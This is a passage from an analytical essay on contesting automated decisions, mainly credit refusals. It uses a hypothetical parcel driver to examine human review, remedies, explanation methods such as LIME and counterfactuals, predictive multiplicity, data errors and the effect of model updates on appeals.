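The bank now has to give the objection to someone who can act on it. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD)'s guidance, *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, recommends examining a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A manager who may change any decision but has three minutes for each file has authority but lacks capacity. The reviewer may also need documents about the model, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for guaranteed access to these documents when the reasoning in a case depends on them. In the driver's case, the developer holds those documents, so the bank should have secured access in its contract.

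Even a reviewer with authority and time has a reason to agree with the machine. In *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, Sarra (2020) expects the reviewer always to confirm the decision, because changing it means explaining to his employer why a system that usually outperforms people was wrong this time. "Always" is probably too strong, since a reviewer who can show that two employers are the same company can easily explain the change. The pressure to confirm is greater when the objection is a matter of judgement. A bank could reduce that pressure by asking for written reasons whether the reviewer confirms or changes the decision.

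*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* proposes that evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to start a review. This seems right, because the driver can't prove much until somebody opens her file. Reversing the decision requires more, and the bank has to choose between two standards for reversal that can give opposite results.

Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 95%. The model estimated the driver's chance at 93%, but it estimates 96% when given the correct number of employers. Refusing her broke the bank's own rule, so the reviewer should reverse the decision. Now suppose the file had been right and 93% was accurate. Out of a hundred applicants like her, 93 would repay, but the bank would refuse all hundred. Freiesleben and colleagues would call those 93 refusals "normatively incorrect", because the bank aims to lend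 to people who will repay, but "epistemically correct", because it kept to its chosen level of risk.

A reviewer who asks only whether the bank applied its threshold to the right facts will reject all 93 applicants. A reviewer who asks whether each applicant will repay might accept some, but those applicants would have to provide evidence that the model didn't have. If the bank doesn't say which question its reviewers ask, applicants will waste effort arguing the wrong case.

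The reviewer then reverses the decision or upholds it with reasons. An answer that repeats the June letter doesn't show that anybody read the objection. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* argues that contestability covers only the submission of a challenge, since an institution can accept one without owing anyone a response. It asks for a named addressee with authority over what is being challenged and a record of the outcome, even if the outcome is a reasoned refusal. Under this scheme, a complaint that the bank receives but never answers counts as a documented failure.

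### Remedy and repair

If the driver wins her challenge in September, she will have been hiring a van for three months. Approving the loan doesn't refund the hire, so a full remedy might include compensation, which the bank will rarely offer unless she asks. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* lists other remedial actions, including review, correction, reconsideration and a rerun of the decision procedure. A rerun takes little effort, but if the model has changed since June, a better score in September doesn't show that the June score was wrong.

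The bank also has to repair what caused the mistake. The courier company may have hundreds of drivers, and the bank's records may count the company twice for all of them. Somebody has to search for the affected files, and the developer has to change how the software matches company names. This step can fail unnoticed when the complaints team closes the driver's case as resolved and nobody tells the developer. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* describes a similar problem with TREWS, a hospital system that warns of sepsis. The hospitals could record every alert that a clinician dismissed, but the dismissals had consequences for the institution only where somebody measured and reviewed the pattern.

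### Why people should be able to challenge decisions

Lenders see when a borrower defaults, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so they learn about only one of their two kinds of mistake. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) makes the same point about hiring managers, who don't meet the good candidates that a system rejected. Appeals are one of the few ways to find these mistaken rejections. But lenders can't use appeals to estimate how common the mistakes are, because the people who appeal are not a representative sample of those refused.

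A challenge also matters to the driver as a person, because the bank is judging her partly by how strangers repaid their loans. Sarra notes that what is true of a population may not be true of one member. The driver is well placed to say where she differs. In TU Delft's *Give people control over AI systems that impact their lives*, the design researcher Kars Alfrink argues that contestable systems respect people's autonomy. He also quotes a Dutch advisory council, which says that people who experience control over life are usually happier and healthier. This argument from well-being is separate and weaker, because a long appeal might make the driver miserable and she would still be entitled to it.

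Challenges also limit power, because an official who must give reasons that someone else can test is less free to decide as he likes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls contestation "the mechanism by which reasons bind". The argument is strongest for public bodies, because people can't take a benefit claim to another welfare office. The parcel driver can try another bank, but she may meet the same pattern there if that bank bought its model from the same developer.

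*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds that people accept decisions that they can question and have reconsidered by someone impartial. Yurrita Semperena (2025) provides some support for this in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, whose crowdsourced study found that explanations and appeal mechanisms made decision-making seem fairer. However, acceptance is a weaker reason than the others, because a bank might gain it for a while with an appeals desk that never reverses a decision.

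### Cost, gaming, delay and unequal skill

Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, raises the concern that human review may be "far too much work for a team of people". The workload depends on how many people object and how long each review takes. If a bank refuses 20,000 loan applications a year, one applicant in twenty objects and each review takes two hours, the bank needs 2,000 hours, or a little more than one full-time employee. If a social media company removes a million posts a day and the same share of users object, even five-minute reviews would occupy more than 500 people. The workload is therefore a good argument against thoroughly reviewing every deleted post, but a poor one against letting loan applicants appeal. Pursuit suggests planning for challenges from the start and involving the people whom the decisions will affect, which should leave fewer bad decisions to appeal,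 although no consultation would have caught the courier company's change of name.

Companies also fear that applicants will game the system. Once people know that the number of employers counts, some will report only one. But a challenger has to document her claims, and the reviewer can ask for her contracts. The risk is greater if the bank publishes its whole model, but the bank could show the model to an independent auditor instead. Advice on recourse carries the same risk, since it tells people outright what to change.

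Delay mostly hurts the applicant, who pays for a hired van every week that her appeal is pending, while the bank loses little. This is why *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* insists on defined timelines. Some systems, such as trading programs, act too fast for anyone to object beforehand. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, accept this and suggest audits afterwards.

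Appeals also favour articulate people, and this problem is harder to solve. An accountant will probably write a better letter than a driver who has been on the road for twelve hours, and if reviewers respond to good letters, the remaining mistakes will fall on people who write bad ones. In interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, Yurrita Semperena found that people's ability to contest a decision depended on their dealings with officials and third parties. Letting an advice centre or a union argue the case would therefore help. It would help more if the bank corrected each mistake for everyone affected, including those who never complained, but that depends on the repair step, which is the easiest to neglect.

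### One decision or the whole system

So far a challenge has meant an attempt to reverse one past decision, which is also how Freiesleben and colleagues use the term. Others use "contestability" in a much wider sense. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) sees problems with relying on a right to human intervention alone. He asks whether the right should cover only decisions with no human involvement or also those that a system effectively shapes. He also warns that people may lack the information to use the right, and that the human who intervenes may introduce their own biases. He therefore proposes "contestability by design", which makes the means of contesting a decision a requirement at every stage of a system's life.

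A bank needs to store the information its software had about each applicant at the time of the decision, or an appeals officer won't be able to look it up later. *Designing for Contestation* quotes Almada's bare minimum, which is that people can "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision". Sarra supports the idea but thinks contesting a decision requires more than getting a human to look at it or voicing an opinion. In Sarra's view, the person affected must be able to argue against the decision, and the organisation must be obliged to reply.

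Alfrink and colleagues (2023) take the widest view, defining contestable AI as open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during design. They drew on the academic literature to identify five features a system should have and six practices for its developers. The bank examples are invented.

| | Element | What it could mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | A second model checks each refusal and sends disagreements to a person |
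| Feature | Interactive control over decisions | Staff can override a score, and applicants can add missing information |
| Feature | Explanations of system behaviour | The letter gives the reasons and says why the bank considers them good ones |
| Feature | Human review and intervention requests | The driver can argue her case with someone who can change the result |
| Feature | Tools for scrutiny | Consumer groups can see how the model performs |
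| Practice | Safeguards before the event | The bank assesses likely harms before it buys the model |
| Practice | Agonistic development, which invites open disagreement | Gig workers dispute the plan to count employers |
| Practice | Quality assurance during development | The developer tests the model for bias |
| Practice | Quality assurance after deployment | The bank monitors refusals for each group of applicants |
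| Practice | Risk mitigation | Staff and applicants learn what the model does badly |
| Practice | Third-party oversight | An outside auditor inspects the model in confidence |

One advantage of the wide view is that the gig workers in the table might stop a bad rule before anyone is refused a loan because of it, which no appeal can do. The wide view also suits adaptive systems, because Alfrink and colleagues want developers to reconsider the likely effects each time a change is proposed. But they worked from a small set of papers, many of which propose measures that nobody has tested in practice. And a bank could hold workshops, publish figures, hire auditors and call its system contestable, yet still have no one who can reverse the driver's refusal.

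### Scoring contestability

Moreira and colleagues tried to measure the wide kind of contestability. Their Contestability Assessment Score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a questionnaire that an organisation fills in about its own system. It covers eight properties. For each one, the organisation divides its mark by the highest possible mark and multiplies the result by a weight, then adds up the eight results. Moreira and colleagues use the example of a hospital system that looks for disease in chest X-rays:

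| Property | Weight | Hospital's mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation (who can challenge) | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards against retaliation or harm | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity (whether challenges change the system) | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
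| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Explanation quality, as users rate it | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

Only clinicians can challenge this system. Patients have no formal appeal, and nobody tells them they have a right to contest its decisions, yet the hospital gets more than half of the possible total. It gets full marks for safeguards that Moreira and colleagues describe as minimal, because the safeguards scale has no value between "none" and "present".

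The weights explain much of this. Openness and ease, the two properties closest to what the parcel driver needs, have a combined weight of 0.19, so a system that nobody can challenge could in theory score 0.81. Even if it also scored zero for safeguards and adaptivity, which mean little without challenges, it could still score 0.59, more than the hospital.

The proposed improvements are odder still. Moreira and colleagues class a formal appeals process and patient education as highly feasible, and calculate that the highly feasible changes would raise the score to 0.622. The moderately feasible ones alone, such as external audits and wider access to logs, would raise it to 0.927. Taken literally, a hospital could come close to full marks without a formal appeal for patients. (The higher figure also gives openness full credit for one mark out of two. By the formula it should be 0.867.)

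A high score doesn't show that challenges succeed, either. The same paper's mathematical definition of contestability includes the success rate of the group that does worst, which is worth measuring, but the score leaves it out. Systems that learn continuously also get the top mark for adaptivity, although they are the hardest to check afterwards for what the model was doing at a given time. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments are subjective. The questionnaire is probably most useful as a checklist, with more attention paid to the individual marks than to the total.

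### What reviewers need before they can take responsibility

The bank's reviewer didn't build the model and may have no independent way to check it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call this epistemic dependence. Their example is recruiters who use HireVue, a system that scores job interviews, and have too little time to watch the recordings themselves. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose giving such users "defeaters", pieces of information that count against an output. An undercutting defeater shows that the system is unreliable in a particular case, for instance because its training data included few applicants with three part-time contracts. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong, such as the courier company's change of name.

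Two military cases show the effects of noticing and missing a defeater. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve more missiles and partly because he distrusted the system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Their equipment had tracked the plane climbing, whereas an attacker would have been descending, but this information appeared on screens far from the one that showed its flight path. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think the crew may be to blame for missing information within their reach. They are more lenient towards a recruiter who has no time to look for such information.

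*Design for operator contestability* (2025) argues that operators, the individuals who work with a system, such as the bank's reviewer, can take responsibility for its outputs only if they can see the reasons against an output and have the authority to act on them. *Meaningful human control* (2021) similarly argues that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and that her authority should not exceed her ability. The bank breaks this rule if it makes its reviewer responsible for refusals but gives her only a score and three minutes. The managers who designed the review should then be held responsible for most of what she misses.

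A reviewer doesn't need to predict what a learning machine will do if she can recognise a bad output and stop it, which partly answers Matthias. But she needs some sign that the output is bad. If nothing in the file suggests a mistake, a careful reviewer may confirm a wrongful refusal without being to blame.

The driver's objection can be that sign. Until her letter arrives, people at the bank might truthfully say they had no way of knowing about the courier company. If the reviewer confirms the refusal without reading the letter, the bank can no longer attribute the mistake to the model.

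## What evidence can overturn a decision

The parcel driver's letter about the courier company may be enough to make a reviewer open her file, but whether it gets her the loan depends on what it proves. Freiesleben and colleagues use definitions and theorems to work out which evidence should make a bank reverse a refusal if the bank wants to follow its own principles. They conclude that the usual explanations of a model's output are not enough, although researchers have long promoted these explanations partly to help people contest decisions.

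### Three decisions about one applicant

The framework compares three decisions about the same person:

- The *normatively correct* decision matches the facts. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it should approve the driver if she would repay and refuse her if she wouldn't.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is the one her features warrant. Features are the measured facts that the model uses, such as income and debts. If *p* is the true probability that someone with her features repays, and *t* is the bank's threshold, the bank should approve her when *p* is above *t* and otherwise refuse.
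- The *actual* decision compares *t* with the model's estimate of *p*, which the model calculates from the features in the bank's file.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. The driver's bank requires a 95% chance of repayment. Its model gave her 93% when her file listed four employers, and 96% when it listed the correct three. If 96% is accurate, her refusal is epistemically contestable. It is also normatively contestable if she would have repaid, but nobody can observe whether she repays before lending her the money.

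Freiesleben and colleagues rank normative contestability as the stronger ground, but a decision can be contestable on either ground without the other. The driver might lose her work next year and default, and the refusal would then have matched the facts by luck. The bank should still reverse the refusal now, because the 96% is all it has to judge by.

### What an explanation can prove

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's data that would have changed the result, such as "with 2,000 less debt, you would have got the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for the smallest such change, which a computer can find without anybody understanding how the model works. They thought these explanations would help people contest decisions, because an applicant who learns that her income counted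 against her can check that figure first. Otherwise she might have to look through tens of thousands of records.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) estimates how much each feature affects a model's score for files similar to one person's. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a program that makes many altered copies of the person's file and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original. A positive weight on income means that higher income raised the score among similar files. If the scores vary too irregularly among those files, no weighted sum will describe them faithfully, though the program can measure how well the sum fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the weights also depend on which copies the program happens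 to draw.

An anchor is a rule that almost always determines the model's result in similar cases, whatever their other features. For example, a model might refuse nearly every applicant who has an almost empty current account and wants a long loan. In a user study in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), people predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, from anchors than from linear explanations.

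An explanation does not show by itself that a decision is wrong. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people have to compare the explanation with their own sense of how things work. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on a set of 1,000 German credit records. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants by a series of simple questions. It refused someone who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. The explanation method LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight in this case. Asking for 38 more does not make someone a safer borrower, so the model must be wrong about something.

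But the refusal at 1,344 may be right and the approval at 1,382 wrong. Common sense requires only that the two decisions agree, and two refusals would agree as well as two approvals. The theorems therefore prove only that there is an error "somewhere", meaning that the decision or the probability estimate is wrong for some file close to the person's own.

In an example adapted from theirs, the threshold is 0.5 and the model is badly distorted. If an applicant's true chance of repaying is *x*, the model estimates it as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise.

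| Applicant | True chance | Model's estimate | Warranted decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| A's counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.52 | refuse | approve |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | approve | approve |

A could correctly complain that the bank would have approved someone almost identical, but the bank should have refused them both. Around B, the model's estimate falls as the true chance rises, so LIME would report a weight with the wrong sign, even though every decision within 0.1 of B is correct.

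Anchors need a different treatment. In the credit data, a simpler tree refused all 83 people in its training data who had a low current account category and a loan duration above 31.5. Suppose that, by common sense, anyone who wants a long loan but has good savings should be approved. Freiesleben and colleagues again infer only that there is an error somewhere nearby, which is too weak a conclusion if the applicant herself has good savings. Their counterexample concerns a person who doesn't meet the common-sense condition. If good savings are sufficient for approval, her refusal is wrong, and she doesn't need the anchor to prove it. The bank will dispute that good savings are sufficient.

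A clash with common sense can still be useful in negotiation. If the bank agrees that a loan of 1,344 is no riskier than the 1,382 its model approves, it must either approve the smaller loan as well or admit that the model approves people it shouldn't.

Clashes are better evidence against a model than against a single decision. The tree that preferred the larger loan was right 68% of the time, while a bank that approved everybody in the data would have been right 70%. Freiesleben and colleagues had let the tree grow without limits, and they picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a less obvious case, a program that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That was a good reason to distrust the program,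 but it didn't show which messages the program had sorted wrongly.

### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The most novel is predictive multiplicity, where models that the data support equally well give different predictions for the same person. Developers make many choices that the data do not settle, including the random numbers used to start training. Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, compare such choices to a coin flip. If those choices had been different, the same developer might have delivered a model that approved the driver.

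Researchers usually count models as equally good if they make about the same number of errors. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), for instance, includes every model whose error on test data is within a small tolerance of a reference model's. Freiesleben and colleagues also require the models to come from the same selection process, so that they all reflect what the developer knows about lending. This lets them speak of drawing a model at random, as their theorem requires.

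Suppose for now that the driver's file is correct. The developer trains 200 equally good models and runs each one on it. Of these, 130 refuse her and 70 approve her. How often does a model drawn at random get her case wrong?

- If her features warrant approval, the 130 are wrong, and the probability of error is 130/200 = 0.65.
- If her features warrant refusal, the 70 are wrong, and the probability of error is 70/200 = 0.35.

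One of these must be true, so the probability is at least 0.35. In general, it is at least the smaller of the two shares. A small sample tends to understate the smaller share. If the selection process produces approving and refusing models equally often, the true bound is 0.5. But two sampled models will make the same decision half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, so the average estimate is only 0.25.

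The theorem concerns a model that has not yet been drawn, so it doesn't show that this refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong. The bank has already drawn its model, and that model and the 129 others that refused her are either all right or all wrong, depending on whether her features warrant refusal. The split is the same in either case, so the reviewer can't tell from the split alone whether the refusal was wrong. To estimate the chance that it was, he would need to know how often the majority is right in such splits. If it usually is, the 130 refusals are evidence for the bank's decision.

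Freiesleben and colleagues list multiplicity among the evidence that warrants reversal, which is more than their theorem supports. Agreement among models doesn't prove a decision correct either. If all 200 models refused her, the bound would be zero, but the models could all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

The bank has good reason not to let a coin flip decide a loan, even if the resulting refusal happens to be right. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) asks how one could justify denying someone parole when an equally good model supports the opposite decision, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) raises the same problem for loans. But this objection applies equally to an approval, so it doesn't show that the driver should get the loan. It supports human review, which *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025)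 proposes for unstable cases in medicine.

The reviewer's next step should depend on how far apart the models' estimates are. If 130 models put the driver just below 95% and 70 put her just above, they nearly agree, and any threshold would produce such borderline cases. If 130 put her at 80% and 70 at 99%, the bank knows little about her, and another document or a phone call could make a big difference.

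A bank could also decide in advance that when similarly accurate models disagree about an applicant, the applicant gets the more favorable result. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested such a rule on data from prisons in Catalonia. They trained 78 similarly accurate models to predict which released prisoners would return to prison, and proposed giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produced, which they call a "built-in appeal". Compared with single models trained on the same data, the rule cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as risks from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders who were missed from 17% to 31%.

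Singh and Castillo defend this trade-off with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and they limit the argument to punitive decisions. A loan refusal isn't a punishment, and a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than an applicant who was refused. The rule also becomes more lenient as the bank trains more models, because an applicant is more likely to get at least one approval from 200 models than from 20.

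Estimates of how many people multiplicity affects vary widely. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) found that, in American data on violent reoffending, models within 1% of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites overall estimates for related data of 44% with linear models and 69.4% with decision trees. In Catalonia, the models disagreed about roughly 30% of prisoners, mostly those near the threshold, and two models drawn at random agreed 91% of the time. A conflict can also mean that only one model differed from the rest. If one of 200 models had approved the driver, the bound would be 0.005, which would give her little basis for a challenge.

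### A wrong file

Errors in the data are a much stronger basis for a challenge. A bank may have an old job on record, count the same debt twice or attach a court judgment to the wrong person. The theorem here assumes that the model's decisions are epistemically correct whenever its data are correct. Under that assumption, if the driver proves her true features and the model approves her on them, the bank's original decision was incorrect.

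The assumption is strong, since no credit model is right about everyone. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a bank could deny the assumption only by questioning the model it relies on. A simpler argument doesn't depend on the model being right. The bank would have approved anybody else with three employers and the same record, so it has no reason to treat the driver differently.

The reviewer could also run the corrected file through all 200 models. If 190 of them now approve her, the result hardly depends on which one the developer happened to deliver. If only 105 approve her, the approval is doubtful, as the refusal was. The bank should still give her the loan, because it doesn't test its other approvals this way.

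Correcting a mistake in a file does not always change the decision. If the correct number of employers had raised her score only to 94%, the bank would have had to fix its records but could still have refused her. Applicants therefore need to find out what a correction would change. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest "what-if" access, which would let a person run the model on a limited number of altered files.

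In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Alice Huang and Thomas Grote reach a similar conclusion using a hypothetical mortgage applicant, Aisha. The bank refuses her because its system records too high a debt-to-income ratio. The ratio is wrong, perhaps because someone mistyped a figure, the data is old, or the bank used the wrong formula. Aisha would notice the error if the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, since she knows that hers is already lower. But a program that generates counterfactuals might mention her savings instead. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be cheaper and more reliable.

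### Evidence the model never had

Sometimes the file is correct but leaves out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues define overruling evidence as additional features that would change the epistemically correct decision if the bank took them into account. A student flagged for cheating by a detection program might produce her drafts and her essay's version history. The parcel driver can show six years of steady income, which the credit model does not use.

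They support using such evidence with Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available to them. They also offer a proof that, with ideal models, using more features never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. As stated, this is true at a threshold of 0.5 but not at every threshold. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 0.60 approves a group of people who each have a 0.61 chance of repaying. Its decision is wrong for 39% of them. New evidence then divides the group into equal halves with chances of 0.55 and 0.67. The bank refuses the weaker half, 55% of whom would have repaid, and approves the stronger half, 33% of whom will default. Its decisions are now wrong for 44% of the whole group.

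The new evidence still helped the bank. A threshold of 0.60 makes sense if a default is one and a half times as bad as a wrongful refusal. With that weighting, the average cost of errors falls from 0.585 to about 0.52 per applicant, so the theorem holds for the cost of errors but not for their number. By the same reasoning, the driver's bank, with its 95% threshold, treats a default as 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

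The theorem also describes a bank that considers the extra features for everybody. In an appeal, though, the applicant chooses what to send and probably won't include evidence of a late payment. The reviewer can allow for this by asking questions.

A more serious difficulty is that no model calculates how much the six years of income should count. The driver has to persuade the reviewer that those years raise her chance from 93% to above 95%, this time assuming that the bank's file was right. Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation, and think banks should be most willing to listen when the model is inaccurate or very uncertain about the person. Wide disagreement among equally good models is useful here because it identifies people the bank ought to learn more about.

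Applicants cannot successfully challenge some normatively incorrect refusals. An applicant may have nothing in her favour today but win the lottery next year, in which case she would have repaid the whole loan. No evidence she could submit now would show that the refusal was a mistake.

### Explanations as leads and as proof

Huang and Grote are less dismissive of explanations, partly because they require less from them. They define contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. This definition covers only an individual's challenge to a past, fully automated decision. They treat whether anyone should use the model at all as a separate question, which they call justification.

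Much of the apparent disagreement arises because Huang and Grote ask what should start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify a reversal. A refusal that an extra 38 would have turned into an approval is surely worth reviewing, and so is a split of 130 to 70, but neither is enough to change the decision. The lower standard for starting a review does have a drawback. Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so a bank that reopened a file for every odd explanation would soon have to reopen most of them.

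An explanation can also lead people to better evidence. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan who is classified by a hospital's model as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. The model has presumably learned that vegans often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much of it. The counterfactual lets him see that his diagnosis is overruling evidence, though it doesn't itself prove the prediction wrong. He can only make this connection if he knows a good deal about iron, and most patients don't.

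In these cases, the error comes from outside what Huang and Grote call the model's internal logic. Aisha's model may apply a sensible rule to a false ratio, and Yaojun's may have learned a pattern that holds for most vegans. Even a perfect explanation of how either model works would not include the correct ratio or the diagnosis. The two papers agree on this point.

They differ most over discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Suppose an employer's model rejects a man but would have offered him an interview if he had been white, with everything else the same. This counterfactual shows that the decision depended on his race. Where the rules forbid that, it may be enough to overturn the decision, even if he doesn't show that the model misjudged his ability. The claim that explanations reveal only an error somewhere nearby therefore applies to complaints about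 accuracy, not to complaints about forbidden reasons.

Other cases of discrimination need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, lost job opportunities because of personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better score would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness had lowered the score but didn't affect his work.

Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual explanation that doesn't mention race is no evidence that race played no part in the decision. A model might still reject a black woman if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. To rule out discrimination on five yes-or-no characteristics, someone would have to check 31 combinations of changes. Huang and Grote call this abundance of possible explanations the "Rashomon problem", a name that other researchers use for the abundance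 of equally good models.

If the bank chooses which counterfactual to send, it can pick a harmless one. Huang and Grote assume that the two sides have opposed interests, while Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that the bank wants to lend to everyone who will repay. Huang and Grote's assumption is safer for designing an appeal, because even a bank that wants good borrowers may not want to admit mistakes. Both groups nevertheless propose much the same remedy, letting people query the model themselves.

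Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions, because with enough answers somebody could reconstruct the model or infer private data. They would also provide case workers to help people decide what to ask. If the parcel driver had ten questions, her first should be about a file with three employers.

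## What adaptation does to responsibility and to a challenge

Ten questions are useful to the driver only if she can put them to the model that produced her refusal. By the time the bank hears her appeal, it may have replaced that model, and the new one may score her differently for reasons nobody at the bank can give.

### The update as a rule

One can write the change from one version of a system to the next as a rule:

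*V*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*V*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

*V*ₜ is the version in use during period *t*, *D*ₜ is the data people gather during that period, and *U* is the update procedure. For a bank's credit model, *U* might mean refitting on the last three months of repayments. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simple case in which the developer starts afresh each time and chooses the parameters that best fit the latest data. Even then, the old version affects the new one, because the bank's decisions under the old version helped to produce the data.

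Systems differ in how often *U* runs and how closely people monitor them. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes three practices. In conventional updating, the developer changes the model occasionally, often because users have reported a problem. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring, but each update is still a separate event. In continuous updating, new data flow back into the model all the time.

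To repeat a past decision, a lender doesn't need *U*. It needs the version that produced the decision and everything that went into it:

- the model's parameters
- its settings, including the threshold for approval
- the applicant's data as the system received them, since somebody may have corrected them later
- the program that turned those data into features
- any stored experience or documents that the system drew on
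- the random numbers, if chance affects the output

Explaining how that version came about also requires the previous version, the training data and the order in which the algorithm processed that data. Hatherley notes that changing the order alone can produce a substantially different model. A lender that deletes a version and later rebuilds it from the data may therefore get a different score for the same applicant. Saving a copy at every quarterly update is much safer and costs little. If a system changes after every case, the lender could save a copy each night and log the day's cases in order, so that someone can replay them up to the disputed one.

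### One applicant and two versions

A man asks a lender for a loan to open a bicycle repair shop. This lender takes more risks than the parcel driver's bank and approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 0.60. In March its model estimates his chance at 0.58, so the lender refuses him. The developer updates the model in May. When the lender hears his appeal in June, the reviewer enters the same data and gets 0.63.

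There is a good case for judging the refusal by the March version. The man says the lender decided wrongly, and that is the version it used. If his data were correct, the lender followed its own rule and treated him like everyone else who scored 0.58 that month. Using the March version also protects applicants when an update lowers their scores. Suppose the lender had counted one of his debts twice, and that on the correct data he scores 0.61 with the March version but only 0.59 with the May one. Without the mistake, he would have got his loan in March. A reviewer who looks only at the May score will turn him down again, and a lender could delay awkward appeals until after the next update.

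On the other hand, the man wants the money now, and by June the lender is using the May version, which draws on two more months of repayments. If he dropped his appeal and applied again, he would get the loan that afternoon. It would be perverse to uphold the refusal because of a score from a version that the lender no longer uses for anybody else.

The choice of version also affects what an appeal can show about fault. If the March version approves him on the correct data, the lender broke its own rule and may owe him something for three months of lost trade. If only the May version approves him, he gets his loan, but the result doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong in March, because the May version didn't exist then. It doesn't clear the lender either, because the lender might have put a carelessly built model into service in March and replaced it in May.

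So the reviewer should run both versions. If he passes on the March version, the lender made a mistake and should normally correct it by lending to him on the March terms. But if the May version put his chance at 0.30 for good reasons, a loan might ruin him, and compensation would be better. If he passes only on the May version, the lender has a reason to lend to him from June onwards. Running both versions gives people who appeal a second chance to pass that others don't get, but the lender can remove most of that unfairness by rescoring the people it refused in March and writing to those who now pass.

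### What the new score proves

Whether the 0.63 in June counts against the 0.58 in March depends on why the score rose.

| Why the score rose | Was the March score wrong? | Who might be at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| New repayments showed that people like him are better risks than the lender thought | Probably | Nobody, if the lender made good use of the data it had in March |
| The developer fixed a programming error | Probably | The developer, if ordinary testing would have found the error |
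| Business improved for repair shops | Not necessarily | Nobody |
| Retraining shifts every score a little at random | Impossible to tell | The lender, if it knew this and still treated a gap of 0.02 as decisive |

The random shift in the last row is predictive multiplicity again, with the rival models in use one after the other.

Often nobody can tell which row applies, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity. Experts who inspect a system cannot say why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same data. In his example, a doctor uses a diagnostic system for two patients with the same symptoms and history, but the system is updated between their visits and gives the second patient a different diagnosis. New training data sometimes make a model less accurate, overall or for a particular group, so the doctor may be wrong to assume that the newer diagnosis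 is better.

His argument is philosophical, and he draws on other people's experiments instead of reporting a new one. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that people who work with a model learn when to trust it, and that an update can make the team perform much worse until the person relearns this. The lender's reviewer has the same problem. If she knew that the March version was unreliable about people with new businesses, she has to find out in June whether it still is.

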